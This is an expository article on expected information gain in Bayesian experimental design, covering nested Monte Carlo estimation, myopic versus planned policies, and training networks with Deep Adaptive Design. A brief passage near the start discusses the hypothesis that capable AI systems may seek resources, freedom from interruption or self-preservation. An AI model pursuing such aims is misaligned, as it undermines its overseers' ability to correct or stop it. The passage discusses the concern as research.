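# Expected information gain as the training objective of policies that choose experiments

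## Measuring what an experiment is expected to teach

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics that chooses experiments by calculation. The experimenter models an unknown quantity and how each possible experiment might turn out, then picks the experiment whose result is expected to remove the most uncertainty. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) introduced the measure that most of the field now uses, expected information gain (EIG). *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method has had successes in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering, but that its heavy computation long kept it out of many practical settings. More recently, researchers have used EIG as an objective for training neural networks on simulated experiments until they can choose informative ones on their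 own.

Lindley had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue outcomes, since a system with a target in the world has a use for money, computing power and freedom from interruption. A system scored only on what it learns seems to have no such target, but it must act on the world to learn from it, which is one reason to doubt that it is safer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the further objection that a capable enough system might develop subgoals such as self-preservation even from the aim of predicting accurately. The paper answers with a special requirement on training, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. How far the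 worry applies to a system that seeks information depends on exactly what its objective counts, so the objective must be defined first.

### From prior to posterior

Write θ for the unknown quantity, which might be the infection rate of a disease or the position of a hidden transmitter. The design, ξ, is whatever the experimenter controls, such as where to place a sensor or which question to ask, and y is the outcome. The *prior*, p(θ), expresses the experimenter's beliefs about θ before the experiment. The *likelihood*, p(y|θ,ξ), gives the probability of each outcome for a given value of θ and a given design. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the beliefs that the experimenter should hold after seeing y:

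$$p(\theta \mid y, \xi) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)\, p(\theta)}{p(y \mid \xi)}$$

The denominator, p(y|ξ), is the probability of the outcome averaged over the prior on θ. Most of the computational difficulty in this field comes from this term.

We measure how much we learn from an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by Shannon *entropy*, H[p(θ)] = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ), with an integral in place of the sum when θ is continuous. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, eight equally likely possibilities have three, and a certain outcome has none. The information gain from an outcome is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior.

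Nobody knows y when choosing the design, so EIG averages the gain over the outcomes that the model itself predicts:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\big[\, H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)] \,\big]$$

This average equals the expected logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior. Bayes' rule says that this ratio is the same as the likelihood divided by p(y|ξ), and substituting one for the other gives the second form:

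$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}\right]$$

*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) interprets the second form as a procedure: draw a value of θ from the prior, simulate an outcome, and compare the probability of that outcome under this θ with its probability averaged over all values of θ. If the outcome is equally probable under every θ, the ratio of the two probabilities is one, its logarithm is zero, and the experiment teaches nothing.

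EIG equals the *mutual information* between θ and y, the average amount by which learning either one reduces uncertainty about the other. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, therefore also write it in terms of the outcome, as H(y|ξ) − H(y|θ,ξ). The first term is the entropy of the outcome, and the second is the entropy that would remain if θ were already known, which is noise. If someone answers a question by tossing a fair coin, the answer has one bit of entropy, but the EIG is zero because all of that entropy is noise.

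EIG measures uncertainty with Shannon entropy, and other measures would give other objectives. *Action-BED* (2026) treats EIG as one case of a general "expected uncertainty reduction". Rainforth and colleagues judge EIG the most common choice and typically the best-performing one.

### A prize in one of eight boxes

Suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes, each equally likely, so the prior has an entropy of three bits. The experimenter may ask one yes-or-no question. If she asks whether the prize is in boxes 1 to 4, either answer leaves four equally likely boxes and an entropy of two bits, so she gains one bit.

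Asking only about box 1 is riskier. A "yes" has probability 1/8 and gains all three bits. A "no" has probability 7/8 and leaves seven boxes, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty, so it gains only 0.19 bits. The average gain is 3/8 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits, which is low because the more likely answer gains so little.

If the answers to the four-box question are wrong 10% of the time, both answers remain equally likely, so the entropy of the outcome is still one bit. But 0.47 bits of that is noise (the entropy of an event with probability 0.1), which leaves 0.53 bits of information, slightly less than the reliable one-box question yields. The log-ratio form gives the same result. A correct answer has probability 0.9 under the true θ and 0.5 on average, so its log-ratio is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. A wrong answer's is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, which is negative because a wrong answer moves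 belief away from the truth. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.53 bits.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Entropy left after "yes" | Entropy left after "no" | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes 1–4, answers always right | 1/2 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Box 1 only, answers always right | 1/8 | 0 bits | 2.81 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Boxes 1–4, answers wrong 10% of the time | 1/2 | 2.47 bits | 2.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

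EIG is never negative, as Huan and colleagues point out, but this guarantee covers only the average over outcomes under the assumed model. A single result can still leave the experimenter less certain than before. Suppose she asks the noisy question twice, with independent errors, and gets "yes" and then "no". The second answer cancels the first, so the eight boxes are equally likely again and her uncertainty rises from 2.47 bits back to three.

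### Learning about θ and looking for the best input

The ranking of the questions also depends on what θ stands for. Suppose the experimenter cares only whether the prize is in box 1. The one-box question now removes all the relevant uncertainty, yielding 0.54 bits, while the reliable four-box question, which ranked first before, yields only 0.14 bits. Huan and colleagues describe the same effect in a more realistic problem, where a sensor is placed to help trace the source of a drifting substance. The best place for the sensor differs markedly depending on whether θ is the position of the source or the concentration at some spot later on. EIG measures learning about whatever a person has chosen as θ, so it depends on what that person wants to learn.

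Experimental design has a different aim from *Bayesian optimization*, though the two are easily confused. Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding the input at which a function is highest, when the function takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. Suppose a chemist can run a reaction at various temperatures. If she wants to know how yield depends on temperature, she should measure wherever a result would most improve her estimate of the whole curve. If she wants the highest yield, she should soon stop measuring in regions that look poor, however uncertain the curve remains there. Bayesian optimization serves this second aim by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and scoring each candidate input on both its predicted value and the uncertainty of that prediction.

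Huan and colleagues call the two problems "essentially different", while Rainforth and colleagues count Bayesian optimization as a special form of adaptive design, since θ can be the location of a function's maximum. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Bayesian optimization includes methods with different objectives. Some maximize information about where the maximum lies. Others, such as the popular "expected improvement" rule, score a trial by how far it is expected to beat the best value so far, so a high result is good in itself. Under EIG, a high result and a low one count the same if they provide the same amount of information about θ.

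### Why the calculation is expensive

The boxes make EIG look easy because one can list every case. With a continuous θ and continuous outcomes the list has no end, and one has to estimate the averages from random draws. Here the denominator p(y|ξ) makes itself felt. The log-ratio form is an average over θ and y of a logarithm, and inside that logarithm sits another average over θ, a different one for every y. Statisticians call the standard remedy *nested Monte Carlo*:

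$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_n, \xi)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid \theta'_m, \xi)}$$

A program draws N pairs of θ and y from the model. For each pair, it draws M new values θ′ from the prior and computes the likelihood of y under each. The number of likelihood evaluations grows as N times M, so 10,000 pairs with 100 new values each require about a million. In engineering problems, a single evaluation can require solving a set of differential equations.

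The estimate is also biased upward, by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/M. Because the logarithm curves downward, the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average, even if the average itself is unbiased. This term is in the denominator, so the estimated EIG comes out too high. According to Huan and colleagues, an error of size ε requires on the order of ε⁻³ computations with the best split between inner and outer draws, where M grows as the square root of N. An ordinary average requires on the order of ε⁻². One more decimal place of accuracy therefore multiplies the work by a thousand instead of a hundred.

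All this computation estimates the value of a single candidate design, but the experimenter needs to find the best among many. She has to search using estimates that *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes as both biased and noisy. Rainforth and colleagues review schemes that remove the bias and recover the ordinary convergence rate, though each sample can still require a lot of computation. Other schemes they review learn an approximation to p(y|ξ) once and reuse it, so that the computation for the two averages adds instead of multiplying. These advances make it practical to evaluate a single design in many problems, but a sequence of experiments multiplies the computation again.

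### Fixed plans, adaptive plans and policies

The designs of T experiments can all be chosen in advance, which is *static* design, or each can be chosen after seeing the earlier results, which is *adaptive* design. Suppose the eight boxes are in a row and every question must have the form "is the prize to the left of this point?" Three questions fixed in advance divide the row into four groups and yield at most two bits, when each group has two boxes. An adaptive experimenter can get all three bits from three questions by asking each time about the middle of the boxes that remain. A fixed plan would need seven questions to get the same information.

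The best adaptive plan can never do worse than the best fixed one, since a fixed plan is an adaptive plan that ignores the results. But the benefit of adapting varies a great deal. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) compared fixed plans with an adaptive rule trained in advance. One test simulated a psychology experiment of 20 questions, each offering a choice between a sum of money today and £100 after a delay. The fixed plan gained about 2.5 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the adaptive rule just over 5. In a model of a spreading infection, with only four observation times to choose, the fixed plan gained 2.02 nats and the adaptive rule 2.11, a difference that hardly justifies a complicated method.

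The conventional way to adapt is to run an experiment, update the posterior, search for the design with the highest EIG under the new posterior, and repeat. Each round requires the whole nested calculation, which cannot be done beforehand because it depends on the results. In a third test by Foster and colleagues, where 30 measurements had to locate two hidden sources of a signal, a conventional method took 8,963 seconds to choose its designs, close to five minutes each. A geologist might accept that delay, but a person answering a survey will not. Foster and colleagues give the example of a political opinion survey in which each answer should guide the next question. The conventional method also gained only about as much information as the fixed plan in this test. Such methods must approximate the posterior, and errors in the approximation make the designs worse. Speed also depends on the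 problem, and a method built partly for the psychology experiment needed 25 seconds for all 20 questions, which a participant might tolerate.

The alternative is to learn beforehand a rule for choosing designs. Such a rule is a *policy*, π, which takes the history h of designs and outcomes so far and returns the next design. The conventional loop is also a policy, but it is slow and is not written as an explicit function. A neural network can represent a policy explicitly. The trained rule in the tests above was such a network, and it made all 30 choices in the location problem in 0.047 seconds.

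This saving is an example of *amortization*. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes it as moving the computation needed to optimize EIG from the time of use to training. The heavy computation is done once, and the same network can then be used for every participant in a survey.

One way to train a policy is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward. Here the action is a design and the reward is information about θ. The total matters because the conventional loop is myopic, meaning that it chooses the best next experiment without considering how that choice affects later ones. A policy can instead train on the total EIG of the whole sequence.

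Training a policy in advance makes it less flexible. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) observes that existing policies of this type are optimized for average performance under the prior used in training, and have no input through which an experimenter could add knowledge about a particular case. A doctor who already knows something about a patient would have to retrain the network to use that knowledge.

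## Planning a whole sequence of experiments for information

A policy chooses different designs in different runs because each choice depends on earlier results, so one can score it by its average performance over simulated runs. To simulate a run, a program draws a value of θ from the prior and applies the policy to get the first design, ξ₁. It draws an outcome y₁ from the likelihood for that θ and design, adds the pair (ξ₁, y₁) to the history, and continues with the same θ until the history h_T holds all T experiments. The policy's score is the information about θ that the history provides, averaged over all possible runs.

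### Why the gains add up

Foster and colleagues call this score the total EIG of the policy, written 𝓘_T(π). Let I_{h_{t−1}}(ξ_t) stand for the EIG of the t-th experiment given the history so far, which is the ordinary EIG with the current posterior in place of the prior. Their Theorem 1 gives two expressions for the total:

$$\mathcal{I}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(h_T \mid \theta, \pi)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_{h_{t-1}}(\xi_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(h_T \mid \theta, \pi)}\left[\log \frac{p(h_T \mid \theta, \pi)}{p(h_T \mid \pi)}\right]$$

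The first expression adds up the EIGs of the separate experiments. The second is the EIG of the whole sequence, viewed as one large experiment whose outcome is the history.

The proof starts from the fact that each stepwise EIG is an expected drop in entropy, from the posterior before the experiment to the posterior after it. Averaging over the histories that the policy produces, and moving the sum inside the average, gives

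$$\mathcal{I}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(h_T \mid \pi)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( H[p(\theta \mid h_{t-1})] - H[p(\theta \mid h_t)] \Big)\right]$$

Every intermediate entropy now appears twice, once with a minus sign as the end of one step and once with a plus sign as the start of the next. These pairs cancel (mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*), which leaves only the two ends:

$$\mathcal{I}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(h_T \mid \pi)}\big[\, H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid h_T)] \,\big]$$

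Total EIG is therefore the expected drop in entropy from the prior to the final posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule, as for a single experiment, gives the log-ratio in the theorem.

The cancellation also holds within a single run. In the game with eight boxes, the experimenter gained 0.53 bits from the first answer to the noisy question and lost 0.53 bits when the second answer contradicted it, so the total gain was zero.

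Rewarding a policy after each experiment therefore does not by itself make it short-sighted. If training maximizes the expected total reward, the best policy is the same as it would be if the whole reward came at the end.

A practical advantage of the log-ratio form is that it contains no intermediate posteriors. Its numerator is the product of the likelihoods of each outcome, which a program can compute directly. The denominator is still an average over all values of θ, but researchers can approximate it well enough to train a neural network on simulated histories.

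### Choosing one step at a time

The conventional loop maximizes the terms of the sum one after another. This need not maximize the sum, because the first design affects how informative the later experiments can be. With two experiments, the total is

$$\mathcal{I}_2(\pi) = I(\xi_1) + \mathbb{E}_{p(y_1 \mid \xi_1)}\big[\, I_{h_1}(\xi_2) \,\big]$$

and ξ₁ appears in both terms. A *myopic* policy picks ξ₁ to maximize the first term alone. A *non-myopic* policy picks it to maximize both together, on the assumption that it will choose ξ₂ well for each possible y₁. When only one experiment remains there is no second term, and the two policies follow the same rule.

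Foster and colleagues illustrate the difference with the problem of making two cuts between 0 and 1 so that the three segments are as equal as possible. The best single cut is at 1/2, and the best cut after that is at 1/4 or 3/4, which leaves one segment twice as long as the others. Planning both cuts together puts them at 1/3 and 2/3.

Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, and that the experimenter learns which segment contains it only after making both cuts. The myopic cuts then yield 1.5 bits and the even cuts 1.58. If she instead learns which side of the first cut θ is on before making the second, the myopic rule cuts at 1/2 and then halves the correct side. This yields 2 bits, the most that two yes-or-no answers can give, so planning ahead cannot improve on it.

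Foster and colleagues also compared the myopic rule with a network trained on total EIG on a small search problem. A hidden source lies on a line, with a standard normal prior on its position, and emits a signal that weakens with distance. The policy may take two noisy measurements. The myopic rule takes the first at 0, the centre of the prior. The network takes the first at about −0.4, where a single measurement is less informative, and takes the second mostly at positions to the right.

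The reason is that a measurement shows roughly how far away the source is but not in which direction. After a reading at 0, the left and right sides are equally likely by symmetry, so the myopic rule is as likely to take its second measurement on one side as on the other. A reading at −0.4 also leaves two candidate positions, but one is more likely than the other. If the source seems to be one unit away, it is near 0.6 or near −1.4, and the prior density is about 2.2 times as high at 0.6, so the policy can plan from the start to search on the right.

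The trained policy achieved a higher total EIG than the myopic rule over the two measurements. Errors in approximating the posterior may have hurt the conventional method in the larger tests, but they cannot explain the difference here, because Foster and colleagues computed the myopic designs by numerical integration over a fine grid of positions. The comparison is therefore fairly direct evidence that planning ahead helps, though only in a problem with one source and two measurements.

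### A sensor that may be wired backwards

In the search problem, the first measurement at −0.4 still provides some information. The constructed example below shows a more extreme case, in which the best first step provides no information about θ.

Let θ be a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensor reports θ without error, but its wiring may be reversed, which would invert every reading. The wiring is reversed with probability 1/2, independently of θ. An experimenter can run two experiments, choosing each from three options: she can read the sensor, test its polarity with a known signal, which shows for certain whether the wiring is reversed, or use a cruder test that reports θ directly, without the sensor, but is wrong 20% of the time, with independent errors.

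Reading the sensor alone yields 0 bits about θ. A reading of 1 is equally likely to mean that θ is 1 and the wiring is normal, or that θ is 0 and the wiring is reversed. Testing the polarity alone also yields 0 bits about θ, because it shows only whether the wiring is reversed. Doing both determines θ and yields 1 bit.

One use of the crude test yields 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, where 0.72 is the entropy of an event with probability 0.2. If she uses it twice, the two results agree with probability 0.68. The value they agree on is then 94% likely to be right, which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty. If the results disagree, which happens with probability 0.32, she still has 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.54 bits, so the two tests together yield 0.46 bits.

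| First experiment | Second experiment | Gain from the first | Gain from the second | Total EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude test | Crude test | 0.28 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Crude test | Sensor reading | 0.28 bits | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Polarity test | Sensor reading | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sensor reading | Polarity test | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The myopic rule chooses the crude test first because its expected information gain, 0.28 bits, is the highest available. At the second step, the sensor and the polarity test would each still give no information on their own, so the rule repeats the crude test and ends with a total of 0.46 bits. A policy that plans both steps together gains the full bit.

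The myopic rule still fails when more experiments are allowed. It never chooses the sensor, because the sensor alone has zero expected information gain and another crude test always has slightly more. Three crude tests yield only 0.59 bits in total. The rule would do better if the crude test were unavailable. The sensor and the polarity test would then tie at zero, and after the rule picked either one, the other would be worth a full bit.

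The planner's choice depends on how many experiments remain, even when its beliefs about θ are the same. It would choose the crude test too if it had one experiment left, but with two left it tests the polarity.

For the gains in the table to add up, the experimenter has to keep track of the polarity as well as θ. A polarity test does not change her beliefs about θ, so if she recorded only those, the sensor would still appear worthless. More generally, Rainforth and colleagues state that when a model contains unknowns the experimenter does not want to learn about, the stepwise EIGs sum to the total only if she updates her beliefs about these as well. Foster and colleagues assume in their theorem that the outcomes are independent once θ is known, which fails here because the polarity links the sensor reading to the polarity test. Rainforth and colleagues give a version in which each outcome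 may also depend on the history, and the same cancellation of entropies applies.

The objective in this example counts only information about θ, so a policy that maximizes it tests the polarity only because this makes the sensor informative. Training on total EIG therefore rewards steps that provide no information about θ themselves but make later experiments more informative. These preparatory steps need not be measurements. The policy could move to a better position or gain the use of a better instrument, provided that the model includes these possibilities and the policy can choose them.

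### Dynamic programming and a moving sensor

Researchers planned sequences of experiments this way before anyone trained a network to do it. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, set up the problem for general models with continuous unknowns, designs and outcomes. Rainforth and colleagues credit them with first proposing a design policy.

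*Dynamic programming* solves a sequence of decisions by starting from the end. Huan and Marzouk describe the situation before experiment t by a state x_t, which has two parts. The belief state is the current posterior over θ, and the physical state is anything else that affects later choices, such as the position of a vehicle carrying the sensor. The value J_t(x_t) is the highest expected reward still obtainable from that state:

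$$J_t(x_t) = \max_{\xi_t}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_t}\big[\, g_t(x_t, y_t, \xi_t) + J_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \,\big]$$

The immediate reward of an experiment, g_t, is usually a negative number representing its cost. After the last experiment, the policy also receives a reward for information, equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the final posterior from the prior, which measures how far beliefs have moved. The average of this final reward over outcomes is the total EIG, so the policy maximizes total EIG minus expected costs.

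Both simpler approaches are restricted versions of this problem. Dropping J_{t+1} gives the myopic rule, which uses feedback from earlier results but does not coordinate with later experiments. Information must then be counted at each step, because the final reward has dropped out too. A fixed plan does coordinate the experiments, but it lacks feedback because its designs cannot depend on the state. In their later survey, Huan and colleagues describe sequential methods as seeking both coordination and feedback. Coordination was enough in the polarity example, where a fixed plan to test the polarity and then read the sensor would also get the full bit.

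An exact solution is rarely possible because the number of possible sequences of designs and outcomes grows exponentially with the number of experiments. Huan and Marzouk approximate J instead. Their program simulates runs with random designs, then works backwards from the last experiment, fitting a simple polynomial to the best reward obtainable from the states those runs visited. It then uses the resulting policy to simulate new runs, which visit more relevant states, and repeats the fit. On a small problem with a known best reward of 0.78, the policies from the final round scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

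Their main test is a search for the source of a chemical leak along a line. A vehicle starts at position 5.5, and the source is probably within a few units of 0. The vehicle takes two measurements and can move up to three units before each, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. The air is still for the first measurement, and a wind then carries the plume 10 units to the right before the second.

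The myopic rule sends the vehicle left, towards the plume, and then has to send it back to the right after the wind has risen. The planned policy generally sends it to the right from the start, which gives a poor first reading but puts the vehicle in place for the second. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the planned policy had an average reward of 0.15, against 0.07 for the myopic rule, each with a standard error of 0.02. These rewards include a penalty for movement, and Huan and Marzouk attribute the myopic rule's low score to the penalty for chasing the plume, so the averages do not show how much extra information, if any, the planned policy gathered.

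In a second version, the vehicle also carries a precise sensor, which it can use only once the posterior variance falls below 3. The prior variance is 4. The best fixed plan still sends the vehicle right, but the planned policy now sends it left, despite a larger movement penalty, because a good first reading may bring the variance below the threshold. About 55% of the planned policy's runs qualified for the precise sensor, compared with 8% under the fixed plan, and its average reward was 0.26, compared with 0.15. Moving left first was somewhat risky, since the runs that qualified averaged 0.51 and the others averaged −0.01.

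The myopic rule would also have moved left first in this version, since its first decision is the same as before. Huan and Marzouk do not report its score. Comparing the planned policies in the two versions is more informative, because the wind, starting position and movement costs are the same and only the precise sensor is new. Adding this sensor reverses the planned first move, although the sensor is of no use until the second measurement.

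These results come from a one-dimensional problem with one unknown number. The program stored each posterior as a grid of 100 points, a method that Huan and Marzouk consider impractical beyond one or perhaps two dimensions. Their policy also takes the posterior as its input, so using it still requires updating the posterior and searching for the next design between experiments, as the conventional loop does. Rainforth and colleagues point out that, for a given model, the history determines the posterior. A policy can therefore take the history as input and output the next design directly.

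## Deep Adaptive Design: training a network to choose experiments

Foster and colleagues' method, Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), represents the policy as a neural network π_φ with adjustable weights φ. Training requires only a prior, a likelihood, and a program that can draw random values from both, and uses no data from real experiments.

### The training loop

One round of training has four steps:

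1. Draw a value θ₀ from the prior. This is the truth in one imaginary experiment, and the network never receives it.
2. Simulate a run of T experiments with θ₀ as the truth, taking each design from the network.
3. Score the finished history by how clearly it singles out θ₀.
4. Change φ slightly in the direction that raises the average score, then start again with new draws.

To train a network to search for two hidden signal sources, Foster and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds of 2,000 simulated searches each, or 100 million in total. In the live experiment, the weights stay fixed, real outcomes replace simulated ones, and each new design requires one pass through the network.

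Foster and colleagues rejected the more obvious plan of training the network to imitate the conventional loop, because each training example would require a full run of the loop, including its posteriors and searches. The network would also learn to be myopic.

### Scoring a history against rival values

The difficulty lies in step 3, because the denominator in the log-ratio form of total EIG, p(h_T|π), is an average over every value of θ. Foster and colleagues estimate it from L further draws from the prior, θ₁ to θ_L, known as *contrastive samples*. The program computes how probable the same history would have been under each of them. Putting θ₀ into the average as well gives *sequential prior contrastive estimation* (sPCE):

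$$\mathcal{L}_T(\pi, L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(h_T \mid \theta_0, \pi)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h_T \mid \theta_\ell, \pi)}\right]$$

The formula is easier to read after taking the factor L+1 out of the fraction:

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\pi, L) = \log(L+1) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(h_T \mid \theta_0, \pi)}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h_T \mid \theta_\ell, \pi)}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to the value that produced the history, if all L+1 values were equally likely beforehand. A policy scores well when its experiments make the true value easy to distinguish from the other L.

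sPCE never exceeds the total EIG, because a history cannot help identify θ₀ among a set of candidates by more than the information it contains about θ. Foster and colleagues prove this by showing that the total EIG minus sPCE is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. This difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(L+1).

In the eight-box example, suppose a policy always finds the prize, so its total EIG is three bits. With one contrastive sample, the sampled box differs from the true one 7/8 of the time, and the score is then log₂2, or one bit. Otherwise the boxes match and the score is zero, so the bound, which is the average score, is 0.875 bits. It rises to 2.25 bits with seven contrastive samples and to 2.95 with 100.

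Leaving θ₀ out of the average gives *sequential nested Monte Carlo* (sNMC), which is the nested Monte Carlo estimate applied to a whole history:

$$\mathcal{U}_T(\pi, L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(h_T \mid \theta_0, \pi)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(h_T \mid \theta_\ell, \pi)}\right]$$

This is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two bounds. It is a poor training objective, though, because a single score can be arbitrarily large. With seven contrastive samples in the box example, there is a 39% chance that none of them is the true box, which makes the denominator zero and the score infinite. Noisy answers would keep the score finite, but a few extreme runs could still dominate the average. Foster and colleagues therefore train on sPCE and use sNMC only for evaluation.

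sPCE has the opposite weakness. The fraction in its second form is a probability, so its logarithm is at most zero and the whole score is at most log(L+1). However good a policy is, 100 contrastive samples cannot credit it with more than 4.6 nats. In the source search, the trained network reached a lower bound of 10.93 nats, and certifying that much takes at least 55,600 samples, since log(55,600) is about 10.93. Each further nat multiplies the number by 2.7. Foster and colleagues used 500,000 for this evaluation, which puts the ceiling at 13.1 nats.

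Foster and colleagues used only 2,000 contrastive samples during training, for a ceiling of 7.6 nats, well below what the finished policy achieved. Training can still succeed because it needs only a direction in which to improve the policy, and a policy whose experiments better distinguish θ₀ from 2,000 contrastive samples will usually gain more information overall. Close to the ceiling, the score barely changes, so it is little help in telling a very good policy from a slightly better one. Foster and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, drawing the contrastive samples from a learned approximation to the posterior. Those samples are harder to tell apart from θ₀, which makes the bound tighter for the same L. They used the prior for simplicity.

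### Finding the direction of improvement

Step 4 requires the gradient of the score, the rate at which the score changes with each weight. Computing it is complicated because changing the weights φ changes the designs, which changes the outcomes, which changes the later designs.

In the source search, the logarithm of a measurement is the logarithm of the true signal strength plus 0.5 times a standard normal random number ε. If the program draws all the ε values first and then holds them fixed, the whole history becomes a differentiable function of φ. Automatic differentiation can then compute a gradient that includes the influence of early designs on later ones, so training accounts for the first design's effect on information that arrives only at the end. Statisticians call this technique *reparametrization*.

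It does not work when outcomes are discrete. A small change to a yes-or-no question changes the probability of a "yes", but the answer itself either stays the same or flips. For such cases, Foster and colleagues use the *score-function* estimator, also known as REINFORCE. Writing g for the quantity inside the sPCE average,

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_T}{d\phi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, g\, \frac{d}{d\phi}\log p(h_T \mid \theta_0, \pi_\phi) + \frac{dg}{d\phi} \right]$$

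with the outcomes held fixed in both derivatives. The first term favours designs that make high-scoring histories more probable. The second accounts for the change in the score when the same outcomes follow slightly different designs.

When there are few enough possible histories, a program can instead sum over all of them exactly. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible histories, while twenty have more than a million. On a ten-question test, Foster and colleagues found no significant difference between the two approaches, with lower bounds of 4.07 nats for the exact sum and 4.04 for the score-function estimator.

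### Why the order of results does not matter

If each outcome depends only on θ and its own design, the posterior after t experiments is

$$p(\theta \mid h_t) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{s=1}^{t} p(y_s \mid \theta, \xi_s)$$

and a product is the same in any order. Two histories with the same results in a different order therefore lead to the same posterior. Working backwards from the last experiment, Foster and colleagues prove that they also lead to the same best next design.

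A network could learn this symmetry from examples, but they built it in. A small network called the *encoder*, E, turns each pair of design and outcome into a list of 16 numbers. The program adds these lists together, and a second network, the *emitter*, F, turns the sum into the next design:

$$\pi_\phi(h_t) = F\left(\sum_{k=1}^{t} E(\xi_k, y_k)\right)$$

The sum has the same length however many results there are, so the same network can choose the experiment at every step. The network also uses the same encoder weights for every result, which keeps it small. The network for the source search has about 5,000 weights. Foster and colleagues report that networks with this structure perform significantly better than networks that have to learn the symmetry.

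The result does not apply to every problem. In the search for a chemical leak, the order of the measurements matters because the vehicle's position depended on its previous move and the wind strengthened between measurements.

### The three founding experiments

Foster and colleagues tested DAD on three simulated problems. Where the table has a range, the two figures are the sPCE and sNMC bounds.

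| Problem | Method | Total EIG (nats) | Time to choose designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, 30 measurements | Random positions | 8.30–8.32 | 0.003 s |
| | Best fixed plan found | 8.84–8.91 | 0.002 s |
| | Iterative variational method | 8.78–9.06 | 8,963 s |
| | DAD | 10.93–12.38 | 0.047 s |
| Money now or later, 20 questions | Fixed questionnaire written by a researcher | 1.86 | none |
| | Best fixed plan found | 2.52 | none |
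| | Adaptive rule made for this task | 3.50–3.51 | 0.090 s |
| | Iterative method partly made for this task | 4.45–4.54 | 25.3 s |
| | DAD | 5.02–5.12 | 0.090 s |
| Infection rate, 4 observations | Best fixed plan found | 2.02 | none |
| | Iterative variational method | 2.08 | 1,935 s |
| | DAD | 2.11 | 0.005 s |

In the source search, two sources lie in a plane, and each measurement gives the sum of their signals plus noise. The trained network first searches in a spiral. After a strong reading, it makes several measurements close together to locate the source. The fixed plan has to spread its measurements evenly.

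DAD ranks first because its lower bound is above every other method's upper bound, though its exact score is uncertain because its own two bounds are almost 1.5 nats apart. It beats the iterative method by at least 1.86 nats, which is nearly the information in three perfectly informative yes-or-no answers. This advantage is not due to a lucky training run, since the lower bound averaged 10.91 nats over 16 runs from different random starts, with a standard error of 0.014.

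The network trained for 30 measurements also outperformed the alternatives when Foster and colleagues stopped it earlier or ran it longer, so training for the wrong number of experiments did little harm here.

In the second problem, the policy chooses the sum offered today and the number of days, D, before the alternative £100 would be paid. In the model, a person values the delayed £100 at 100/(1 + kD) pounds. The unknowns are k, which measures impatience, and α, which measures how erratically the person chooses. DAD's questions quickly settle near the point where the person would find the two offers equally attractive. Far from that point, the answer is predictable and so gives little information.

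The third problem is a model of infection in which 50 healthy individuals become infected at an unknown rate θ. The policy chooses when to count the infected, and does this four times, each time with a new group. DAD gains 2.11 nats and the iterative variational method 2.08. This difference is about the size of the standard error, so the two gain about the same amount of information and differ only in speed. Another method, which also works for models without a likelihood formula, took over seven hours for a single run.

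### Why a fast method beat slow ones

DAD often did better than methods that recompute everything between experiments. Foster and colleagues had expected it might do somewhat worse, because amortization normally sacrifices some accuracy for speed. They suggest that DAD did better because it does not depend on an approximate posterior and can plan ahead.

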